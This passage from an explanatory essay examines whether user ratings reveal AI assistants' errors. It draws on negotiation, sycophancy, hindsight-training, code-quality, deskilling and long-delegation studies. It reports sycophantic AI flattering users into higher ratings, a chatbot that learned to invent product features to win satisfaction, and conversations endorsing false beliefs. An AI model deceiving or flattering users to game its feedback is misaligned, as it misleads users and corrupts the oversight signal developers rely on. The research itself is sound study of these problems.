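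The p-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least this large if the choice of model made no difference.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
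| Satisfaction with each deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |
| Fairness of each deal (4 is fair to both sides) | 4.05 against 4.06 | not given |
| Run ranked higher by people who had both models | 17 people against 11 | 0.345 |

The median item sold for $12, so these price differences are substantial. In the real market, the average person bought 2.7 items and sold 2.7. At that rate, having the weaker agent would cost someone about $14 in prices alone. Some individual differences were much larger. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku asked only $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35.

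Anthropic cautions that the completed deals were not a random sample. If Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, the price figures may overstate their skill at bargaining. But the experiment compares two agents' results with each other, not with the best possible deal, so the full opportunity cost could be larger.

Both models worked from the same interviews, so the gap was in bargaining skill, not in understanding what users wanted. Project Deal shows how well people notice a worse result, whatever caused it. It also treats a better price as a better outcome, which may not be true for everyone. One participant told the interviewer that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and not as a haggler, so he might have been glad to sell for a little less.

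### Whether the losers noticed

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the people with weaker agents "had no idea they were losing out." Anthropic makes the weaker claim that they "didn't seem to notice", which the survey supports.

Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results. If all 28 had chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 35% of the time, so the result is no evidence that anybody noticed a difference. It is also only weak evidence that nobody did, because if 65% of all users preferred their Opus results, a test with 28 people would detect that preference less than a third of the time.

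A simple model gives a rough idea of how many might have noticed. If a share *n* of the group recognised the better run and everyone else guessed, then

*n* + (1 − *n*)/2 = 17/28

which makes *n* about 21%. With so few people, the true share could be anything from zero to about a half.

Even this assumes that the Opus run was better for each person. The two runs often differed in the goods people got as well as the prices, and a participant who liked what Haiku bought for her could sensibly rank that run first despite the worse prices. Nobody knows how the 28 would have voted with full information, so their votes can't be checked against a correct answer.

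The fairness ratings are less informative than they seem. A seller can think $35 is a fair price for a ruby even after missing a buyer who would have paid $65. The scale also runs from unfair to one party (1) to unfair to the other (7), so one deal at each extreme would average out to a perfectly fair 4. Satisfaction ratings leaned towards Opus, and the p-value suggests the true difference could be as large as 0.7 points. Some people may also have noticed losing a couple of dollars but not cared.

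The survey made differences in results easier to notice than they would be in ordinary life, because participants saw all four sets of results and a real customer sees only one. The owner of the ruby, for example, could have compared $65 with $35. If people have trouble ranking their results when they can see the alternatives, they would probably do worse when they can't. But the survey also made differences harder to notice, because the Haiku results existed only on paper and nobody had told participants that the agents differed. Participants were also volunteers from an AI company, who may view AI agents more favorably than most people do.

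Project Deal also produced a value-inference error that was easy to detect. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly but wrongly assumed that he wanted a second board. He could see the error without knowing what else was for sale, because he already had the same board. If the agent had instead bought him a decent board while a colleague was offering one he would have liked more, he would probably have been pleased.

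### Advice that agrees with the user

In Project Deal, satisfaction hardly changed when the outcome got worse. In some studies of advice, people gave higher ratings to the version that did them more harm. Much of this research concerns sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with its users, flatter them or validate their actions.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a dispute from an online forum, whose members had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI set up to take one side or the other. The researchers chose which side the replies took, but a sincere assistant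 would give much the same advice as the endorsing replies if it wrongly inferred that people who describe a quarrel want reassurance.

People who received the endorsing replies became 25% to 62% more convinced that they were right, depending on the experiment, and 10% to 28% less willing to make amends. They also rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same adviser again. Some called the AI "objective" or "honest" when it had only echoed their views.

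The forum's verdict gives the first two experiments an independent standard, though it reflects only one online community. The live conversations had no such verdict. Some of those participants may have been in the right, and for them an apology was not obviously the better outcome. The experiments also lacked a neutral adviser, so they can't show whether people liked being endorsed or disliked being criticised.

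Ratings also depended on who participants thought had written the advice. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Those who believed a person had written it rated its quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the replies influenced both groups about equally.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests why people come back to a sycophantic AI. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI or used no AI. The gap between users' inclination to ask friends and family for advice and their inclination to ask the AI was smaller with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. Feeling understood by the AI accounted statistically for 59% of this difference, while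 greater certainty did not explain it. Users who feel understood have little reason to check whether the AI has misread them.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) provide the best evidence on the other side. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

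The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised favouring the user's initial leaning. It still reduced users' errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. It also moved users away from their initial leanings on average, although 82% of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. The information in its advice apparently influenced users more than its sycophancy did.

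Users also rated the more sycophantic version slightly worse, by 0.07 points out of 5 for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. It reduced errors less than the ordinary version did, although that difference was not always statistically significant. The ratings therefore favored the version that helped users more, but by so little that a developer would need thousands of conversations to detect the difference. Participants' certainty rose more with the more sycophantic version, even though it reduced errors less, much as programmers in laboratory studies stayed confident about defects they had missed.

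The two sets of experiments made different comparisons, which may explain their different results. Cheng and colleagues compared telling people they were right about their own conduct with telling them they were wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a moderate amount of agreement with a large amount, mostly on questions that didn't reflect on anyone's character. People may like some agreement but find more of it tiresome. If so, ratings protect users against an AI that flatters them absurdly, but much less against one that is only a little too agreeable.

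Conlon and Schwardmann could not measure the quality of decisions that depended on personal preference, such as how much to give away. They report that people became more certain of having chosen well, and count this as an improvement. But someone the AI had talked into the wrong choice would also feel more certain. The evidence that AI advice helps people is therefore weakest for decisions of this kind, which are also the ones where value-inference errors mainly arise.

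### Ratings of real conversations

Experiments last minutes or weeks and use topics that researchers choose. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead studied how people actually use a chatbot, by having AI models screen 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 and classify them for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could give the user false beliefs, or if she lets the AI make moral judgements or decisions that ought to express her own values.

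Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. However, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate level of one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 others with a thumbs up or thumbs down from the user. Those with moderate or severe potential of any kind received a larger share of thumbs up than conversations in general. So did conversations in which the user had visibly come to believe something false and, for example, acted on a conspiracy theory that the AI had endorsed. Most of these users went on believing the falsehood.

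Approval was below average in another group, users who had sent a partner or relative a message that the AI wrote for them and then came back to say things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". They had asked for a message and received one, and nothing suggests that the AI meant them harm, but it had written something they would not have wanted to say.

This comparison is partly circular, so it does not show that ratings generally catch such errors once the consequences arrive. The classifier often recognised these cases because the user expressed regret, and people who have just expressed regret seldom give a positive rating. A user who regretted the message but never returned to the conversation would not be in the group. The low ratings show only that people can report an error they have noticed.

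The high ratings also have more than one possible explanation. Flagged conversations only had the potential for harm, and some of those users may have wanted exactly the help they got. People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and a thumbs up for a whole conversation doesn't show whether the user would have preferred a more careful answer. The classifier was within one level of human judges' ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always chose "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

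Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers in place of human raters during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and used the model to choose one. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. Selecting with the preference model therefore did not make disempowering answers less common, though it did not simply reproduce users' enthusiasm for them either.

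### How much a satisfied user reveals

Satisfaction remains useful because it is cheap, arrives with almost every task and is sometimes the only evidence there is. How much it reveals depends on how differently the principal would react to a good result and a bad one. Say that 10% of the assistant's choices are wrong, and that the owner is content with 95% of the right ones. For the colour of bowls, she is content with only 5% of the wrong ones. If she is content with a given order, the chance that the colour is wrong falls from 10% to

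(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%

For suppliers she never saw, she might be content with 90% of the wrong choices. Knowing that she is content then lowers the estimated chance of an error only slightly, from 10% to about 9.5%.

On some matters, the principal's reaction settles the question. If she likes the blue bowls, they were a good choice, whatever an expert thinks. Her reaction also settles how much freedom she wants to give an assistant. Most of the students who objected when an agent emailed a professor without checking with them thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues interpret this as dissatisfaction with the agent's use of authority rather than the quality of its work. A grader who looked only at the email would have missed that dissatisfaction. A single overall rating would not have shown it either, because the same students gave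 the agent 4.70 out of 5 for its potential to help ordinary users.

Ratings may also depend more on the rater than on the work. Before participants started a task, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) measured how comfortable they were with delegating to AI. Those who were more comfortable were more satisfied afterward (a correlation of 0.53) and more confident in the result (0.68), but their work was not measurably more valid or complete. The study was small and could have missed a modest link between comfort and quality. Still, a developer comparing two assistants by their ratings would first have to make sure that the two groups of users were equally trusting.

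People's judgements can be more informative when they see more than one result. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants trained a software agent by correcting it, and some of them saw demonstrations that highlighted contrasts in its behaviour. This group trained better agents, with an average score of 9.77, compared with 9.02 for people who saw random demonstrations and 8.11 for a control group. It was also the only group in which people who chose to rely on their agent had better agents than those who didn't.

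The researchers deliberately made the agent's mistakes fairly easy to spot. The mistake in the glassware example is harder to spot, because an assistant that left the cooperative off its shortlist would probably leave it out of any comparison too.

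## Studies that follow outcomes over time

A principal who is satisfied at first can discover an error later, as when the coating on the shop owner's frying pans peels after two years. By then, however, the error has occurred many times and its cause may be hard to trace.

### What delay does to correction

Suppose the assistant answers customers' emails in one curt line because it assumes the owner wants them answered quickly. She cares more about keeping her regulars, and the curt replies cost her $50 a week in lost sales. She finds out only when the drop shows in her accounts. She loses $50 if that takes one week and $2,500 if it takes fifty.

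She may also blame the wrong thing. Little else changes in a week, but in a year a rival may open down the street. If she blames the rival and cuts her prices, she may need another fifty weeks to see that this hasn't brought her customers back. Let *m* be the chance that she picks the wrong cause each time she looks for one:

expected loss = weekly loss × weeks of delay / (1 − *m*)

The table uses invented values of *m* that rise with the delay.

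| Weeks until the drop shows | Loss if she finds the cause at once | Chance that she blames something else | Expected loss | Average rating after her first complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 10% | $56 | 3.0 |
| 10 | $500 | 40% | $833 | 4.6 |
| 50 | $2,500 | 75% | $10,000 | 4.9 |

The formula underestimates how well an owner does if she rules out each explanation as it fails, but it also leaves out what the wrong remedies cost her, such as the price cuts.

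The last column assumes she rates the assistant 5 out of 5 every week until she discovers the problem, then gives it a 1. A corrigible assistant would stop writing curt replies as soon as she complained. But if its developer trains the next version on her ratings, fifty weeks of 5s will far outweigh the single 1.

### Feedback after the consequences

One remedy is to collect feedback after people know how things turned out. Waiting years for each rating would make training impractical, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), proposed simulating the consequences and showing them to the evaluator before asking for a rating.

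The method distinguishes two ways of valuing a conversation with an AI. The foresight value is how well the user expects things to go, given what she believes when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is how well a separate model of the world, which ignores what the AI told her, predicts things will go.

Say a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has an 8K screen and −1 if it doesn't. If she thinks the two are equally likely, buying it has a foresight value of 0. A chatbot that makes her 95% sure the screen is 8K raises this to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the screen is not 8K, the hindsight value of buying it is −1 whatever the chatbot said. The chatbot's words can affect the hindsight value only by changing what she does.

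Training then works as follows:

1. A chatbot answers a customer's questions about three products, and she buys one or none.
2. A world model simulates the result, such as whether the television meets her requirement.
3. An evaluator who knows the result compares two such interactions and picks the better one.
4. Training steers the chatbot towards the kind of interaction that evaluators pick.

Liang and colleagues also prove that more hindsight brings feedback closer to the ideal. Suppose each step of the future counts γ times as much as the one before, and the evaluator sees *N* steps. When she compares two outcomes, the difference in value that she sees can be wrong by at most

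γ^(*N*+1) × (best possible reward per step − worst possible reward per step) / (1 − γ)

The possible error shrinks exponentially as *N* grows, at a rate that depends on γ. If a step is a week and γ = 0.9, the possible error falls below the gap between the best possible week and the worst after 21 weeks of hindsight. If γ = 0.99, that takes 458 weeks, or nearly nine years. A principal who cares about the distant future therefore needs far more hindsight. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator sees everything that matters during those weeks.

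In the experiments, the chatbot had access to each product's price and eight features, while the customer had to ask for this information. True utility was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if her purchase failed her requirement. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the evaluator and the world model.

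When Liang and colleagues trained the small model Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback, its satisfaction score reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked, although nobody had instructed it to deceive. Training with simulated hindsight instead resulted in lower satisfaction, at 0.41, but higher true utility, at 0.18.

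They then tested two versions of another small model on 200 people, each randomly assigned to one version. Participants shopped for a product with an assigned requirement and rated the chatbot, then rated it again after those who bought something had learned whether it met the requirement.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
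| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings barely showed that one chatbot was much worse than the other. Because the chatbots were assigned at random, the difference in outcomes is good evidence of the training's effect. But the researchers gave participants their requirements, so participants had no wishes of their own for the chatbot to misread. Hindsight could also expose a bad purchase, but it didn't show buyers whether a cheaper product would have met their requirement, and people who bought nothing learned nothing new.

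The simulator can be wrong too. When the researchers replaced the large world model with the small chatbot's own model, which simulated outcomes less accurately, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, a difference that could be due to chance. They argue that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by giving the customer false hopes.

This argument holds for what the chatbot says about a product, but it doesn't address which product the chatbot recommends. If the simulator wrongly predicts that cheap coatings last ten years, training will favour the cheap pans. A simulator can also repeat the error about values. If a language model simulates the shop owner as someone who buys on price, the simulated owner will be pleased in hindsight with the cheaper bowls. A human evaluator could supply the right values if the simulation mentions the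 potter. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

### How long faults in AI-written code last

Software projects keep a dated record of every change, so researchers can study the real consequences. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), Liu, Widyasari and colleagues collected 302,579 changes by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 public projects. They used automated tools to scan the files for problems before and after each change, then checked whether each new problem was still in the latest version.

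The scans found 484,366 new problems. Of these, 89.3% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Another 6.0% were errors that could make a program fail, and 4.7% were security risks. Of the problems the researchers could track, 22.7% remained in the latest version.

Of the problems more than nine months old, 22.8% were still present, compared with 21.3% of those less than three months old. This suggests that developers fix a problem early or tend to leave it, since steady repair would leave a smaller share of the old ones. However, the older and newer changes also came from different projects and tools. One maintainer removed an unused variable after one day, while an undefined variable that crashed the program lasted 42 days. A web request with no time limit, which can make a program hang, had been in the code since December 2024.

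A problem can survive even after a developer notices it, if they decide it isn't worth fixing. Some problems also disappear unnoticed when a developer rewrites the code for another reason. The measurements are also somewhat noisy. In a sample that two of the researchers checked by hand, about 86% of the reported problems were real, and the label for whether a problem had survived was right about 85% of the time.

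Liu and colleagues did not run the same test on human-written code, so their figures can't show whether AI makes code worse. Studies that do make the comparison disagree. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers undid changes by Claude Code 32% less often than changes by people. AI changes also came immediately before human bug fixes less often than their share of all changes would predict, though this second measure doesn't count faults that an AI later fixed. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that code with AI involvement needed slightly more follow-up fixes and took significantly longer to stabilize. Developers choose which jobs to give an AI, so differences between the jobs could partly explain either result.

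### What a flat revert rate can show

The longest record from a single company suggests a different problem, that people may look less closely as the volume of work grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging makes it part of the product.

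By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose 2.31-fold. AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests by the end. Yet the share that developers opened to undo earlier work fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature.

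This is reassuring about conspicuous faults. If AI had doubled output by flooding the product with code that crashed, developers would have had to undo much of it, with or without careful review. But a revert requires somebody to notice the fault, so

revert rate = share of changes with a fault × share of those faults that somebody notices and reverts

In this invented example, the company reverts 2% of its changes throughout. The same revert rate can occur with very different numbers of remaining faults.

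| | Changes | Faulty | Reverted | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| After AI, better code | 2,000 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| After AI, no change in quality or checking | 2,000 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| After AI, worse code and weaker checking | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Checking may have weakened. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84% and may have caught faults that people would have missed. Human review declined for all kinds of changes, and He et al. also found that AI-written changes were no less likely to get it than other changes by the same developer in the same month.

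*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined public projects from 224 other organisations and found a similar tendency for human review to decline as evidence of automation increased. The review rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for other changes, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor.

He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out harm that reverts and quick fixes miss, such as outages or code that becomes hard to maintain. Evidence on these slower harms is mixed. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, which found no disadvantage when other developers later extended code written with AI help. But Liu and colleagues report that an earlier study by He and others, of 807 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor,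 found a brief gain in speed and a lasting increase in complexity. A feature that works correctly but isn't what the company wanted might not appear in any of these records, because developers have no fault to fix.

The company's developers chose when to start using AI, so the study was not a randomised experiment. It is still stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, because He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This cancels out anything that affected everyone equally, such as a busy season. They could not do this for the company-wide fall in human review, which has no comparison group.

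### Whether people keep the skill to notice

A delayed harm can also affect the principal's own abilities. When the shop owner asks which supplier offers the best terms, she wants a quick answer that day. If she also wants to stay able to judge suppliers herself, an assistant that infers only the first wish has misread her. Every answer may be correct, so she has nothing to complain about. As her judgement weakens, she becomes less likely to catch the assistant's other errors, even if the assistant never changes.

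The best evidence that AI help can reduce learning is a randomised experiment. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant able to write the full solution. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone then took a quiz about the library without using AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people need to check an AI's work.

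The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could. An assistant that inferred from this that a programmer wanted only speed would just write the code, even though a programmer who learns a library at work usually expects to use it again.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. Those who delegated the work entirely took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Those who had the AI write the code and then worked to understand it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Access to the AI was assigned at random, but how people used it was not, so the second group may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

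The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it shows that people learned less, not that they lost a skill they already had. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also tested people on logic puzzles immediately before and after they had access to AI. Those who asked the AI for help did worse once they no longer had access to it, but they may have found the puzzles harder to begin with.

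Medical research provides evidence about skills that people already have. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. An AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. Chance is unlikely to explain this fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

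Other explanations are harder to exclude, because this was a before-and-after comparison with no group of doctors who never used AI. The patients may have differed, for example. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Busier doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

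A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), then tested what happens when the AI is taken away. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the procedures in which a doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
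|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors did better with AI, and when both groups later worked without it, neither did significantly worse than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline.

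The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish figure. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and no comparison group worked without AI throughout. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not, then tested both groups without it, would separate the effect of AI from those of practice and workload.

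Hospitals could look for a loss of skill because they record what doctors find without AI, but most workplaces keep no such record. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, not whether they are acquiring new ones. It claims only that these data would be a poor way to find out whether AI is eroding learning on a large scale, not that this is already happening.

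Two programmers can produce the same work with AI help and differ greatly in skill. To deal with this, Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site and linked them to contests that forbid AI. The shop owner could test herself similarly by choosing one supplier a month before she looks at the assistant's choice. That would take time, and an assistant that has inferred she only wants quick answers is unlikely to suggest it.

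## Simulations of many delegated decisions in sequence

Testing herself on one supplier a month would not show the shop owner how much a thousand small decisions by her assistant cost her in total. The total depends on how large the assistant's errors are, but even more on whether they share a cause.

Suppose each decision costs the principal either $10 too much or $10 too little, with equal probability and independently of the others. Most of these errors cancel out. After 1,000 decisions, the standard deviation of the total (roughly, how far it typically lies from zero) is $10 × √1,000, or about $316. If every decision instead costs her $10 too much, she loses $10,000.

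| Decisions | Typical total if errors are random | Total if every error is a $10 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | $316 | $10,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 |

The errors don't have to be identical to add up. If any two of them have a correlation of *q*, the standard deviation of the total over *n* decisions is

$10 × √(*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *q*])

With 1,000 decisions and a correlation of 0.01, this comes to $1,048, more than three times the figure for independent errors. She could not detect such a weak correlation by comparing a few orders.

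Independent errors cancel only if a mistake in one direction makes up for a mistake in the other. If the assistant orders ten bowls too many one month and ten too few the next, its average order is right, but the owner pays for storage in the first month and turns customers away in the second.

### Why a misread preference keeps costing money

A value-inference error tends to push every decision the same way, because the assistant uses the same mistaken model of its principal each time. Suppose that getting an order a day sooner is worth $3 to the principal, but the assistant believes it is worth $8. The assistant rightly pays for faster delivery when it costs less than $3 and rightly declines when it costs more than $8. When the price is between $3 and $8, the assistant pays, and the principal loses the difference between the price and $3. The assistant never makes the opposite error of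 declining a faster delivery that the principal would have wanted.

If the price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, the assistant gets half the orders right and costs her an average of $2.50 on each of the others. Over 1,000 orders, she loses $1,250.

When an assistant misreads a quantity on an invoice, the cause is usually something about that invoice, and the next mistake may go the other way. Some errors of skill do repeat, such as when a faulty program rounds every order up. An assistant that learns from each order may also correct a mistaken view of what speed is worth, but only if the results reveal the mistake.

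### Losses that compound

Errors can compound if each step starts from the result of the one before, as when an assistant keeps revising the same business plan. If it preserves 99% of the plan's value at each of 200 steps, the fraction left at the end is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. If each step is instead equally likely to raise or lower the value by 1%, the typical result after 200 steps is (1.01 × 0.99)¹⁰⁰, or about 99% of the original value. Repairs also make a large difference. If somebody restored the plan to its full value every 20 steps, it would never fall below about 82%, but that person would first have to notice that something was missing.

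*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how faults accumulate when nobody repairs them. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, released in April 2026, simulates long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

Every editing instruction was paired with one that reverses it, so that people did not have to grade each edit. For example, a language model splits a non-profit organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original document, so any difference in content is damage. Each model made ten round trips per document, or 20 interactions. The model had no memory of earlier interactions and received the document as the previous step had left it.

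A separate program for each field compared the result with the original. The program for recipes treated 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as the same, but heavily penalised a change from 200 g to 800 g.

All 19 models damaged the documents, and their final scores averaged about 50%. The three frontier models did better, losing about 25% of the content on average. In the table, a critical failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points.

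| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a critical failure by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

The damage was much less even than a constant loss of about 1.4% per interaction, which would compound to 25% over 20 interactions (0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.986). Critical failures caused about 80% of it, while many other round trips left the document almost perfect. A user who checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's first two edits would have found no critical failure in 93.5% of runs, and might reasonably have stopped checking.

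Assuming a constant rate of decline also gives poor predictions for longer jobs. In an extended test, GPT-5.4's score was about 73% after 20 interactions. At the same rate, it would have fallen to about 21% after 100, but it was 59%, possibly because the test repeated the same few edits, and an edit that had left a document intact once was likely to do so again.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. The shop owner would probably notice a missing page in her accounts sooner than a wrong amount, so the remaining damage may become harder to see as models improve. Laban and colleagues did not test this because no users took part.

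Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking. It adds that commercial products can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. But basic tools for editing files and running code lowered the final scores of the four models that used them by an average of six percentage points. Most models edited Python code with almost no loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a final score of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

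The three frontier models are now out of date. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so newer models probably do better than these three.

The errors in DELEGATE-52 are execution errors, because the instructions stated exactly what to do. A model that split the accounts perfectly by type of expense would get full marks even if the owner would have preferred them split by supplier. The benchmark therefore shows how unnoticed errors compound, but not how often an AI misreads what someone wants.

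### When ongoing correction is enough

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only the AI's average behaviour counts, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the AI. If circumstances change and the AI starts deciding badly in such a situation, its developers can retrain it on the new cases before the total loss becomes large.

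Let *w* be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions the AI makes before new data can change its behaviour, and *T* the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is for the loss, compared with an aligned AI, to be at most proportional to

*w* × *k* × √*T*

With *w* = $10, *k* = 10 and a constant of 1, this limit is $3,162 for 1,000 decisions, or about $3.16 each. For a million decisions, it is $100,000, or 10 cents each. Mathematicians have proved such limits for learning problems simpler than training a neural network, and Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

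The argument depends on developers being able to train the AI on a good measure of what its decisions were worth. This assumption fails when errors share a cause and the principal can't see them. Each order still matters little, and the developer can retrain the assistant as often as it likes. But the owner's new ratings are as high as her old ones, so the retrained assistant makes the same mistake. Her loss grows in proportion to *T* rather than √*T*. If she loses $10 on each order, she loses $10,000 over 1,000 orders, and a million orders from shops like hers would cost their owners $10 million.

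Christiano proposed the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good training objective. He also warned that even in that setting, AI could cause enormous trouble if the situation got worse through thousands of small changes that people didn't understand.

### Checking a random sample

An audit can supply some of the information that the owner's ratings leave out. Suppose her accountant picks orders at random and estimates how much more each one cost her than the option she would have chosen. His estimates are rough, with a standard deviation of $50, so a $10 bias is invisible in any single order. But the average of *n* estimates has a standard deviation of only $50/√*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, he needs

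*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (50/10)² = 196 orders

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard multipliers for those two probabilities.

The required sample size depends on the size of the bias and the roughness of the estimates, but hardly on the total number of orders. The accountant would have to check about 20% of 1,000 orders but only 2% of 10,000. If each check takes $20 worth of his time, the audit costs $3,920, while the bias costs $10,000 per 1,000 orders. Detecting a $5 bias would take 784 checks, four times as many. If his estimates were more precise, with a standard deviation of $20, he could detect the $10 bias by checking 32 orders.

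The accountant has to choose orders at random, because an owner who checks only the odd-looking ones will miss a bias that doesn't make any order look odd. Random samples are less useful for finding rare, severe faults like those in DELEGATE-52. If 1% of decisions contain such a fault, the accountant has to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

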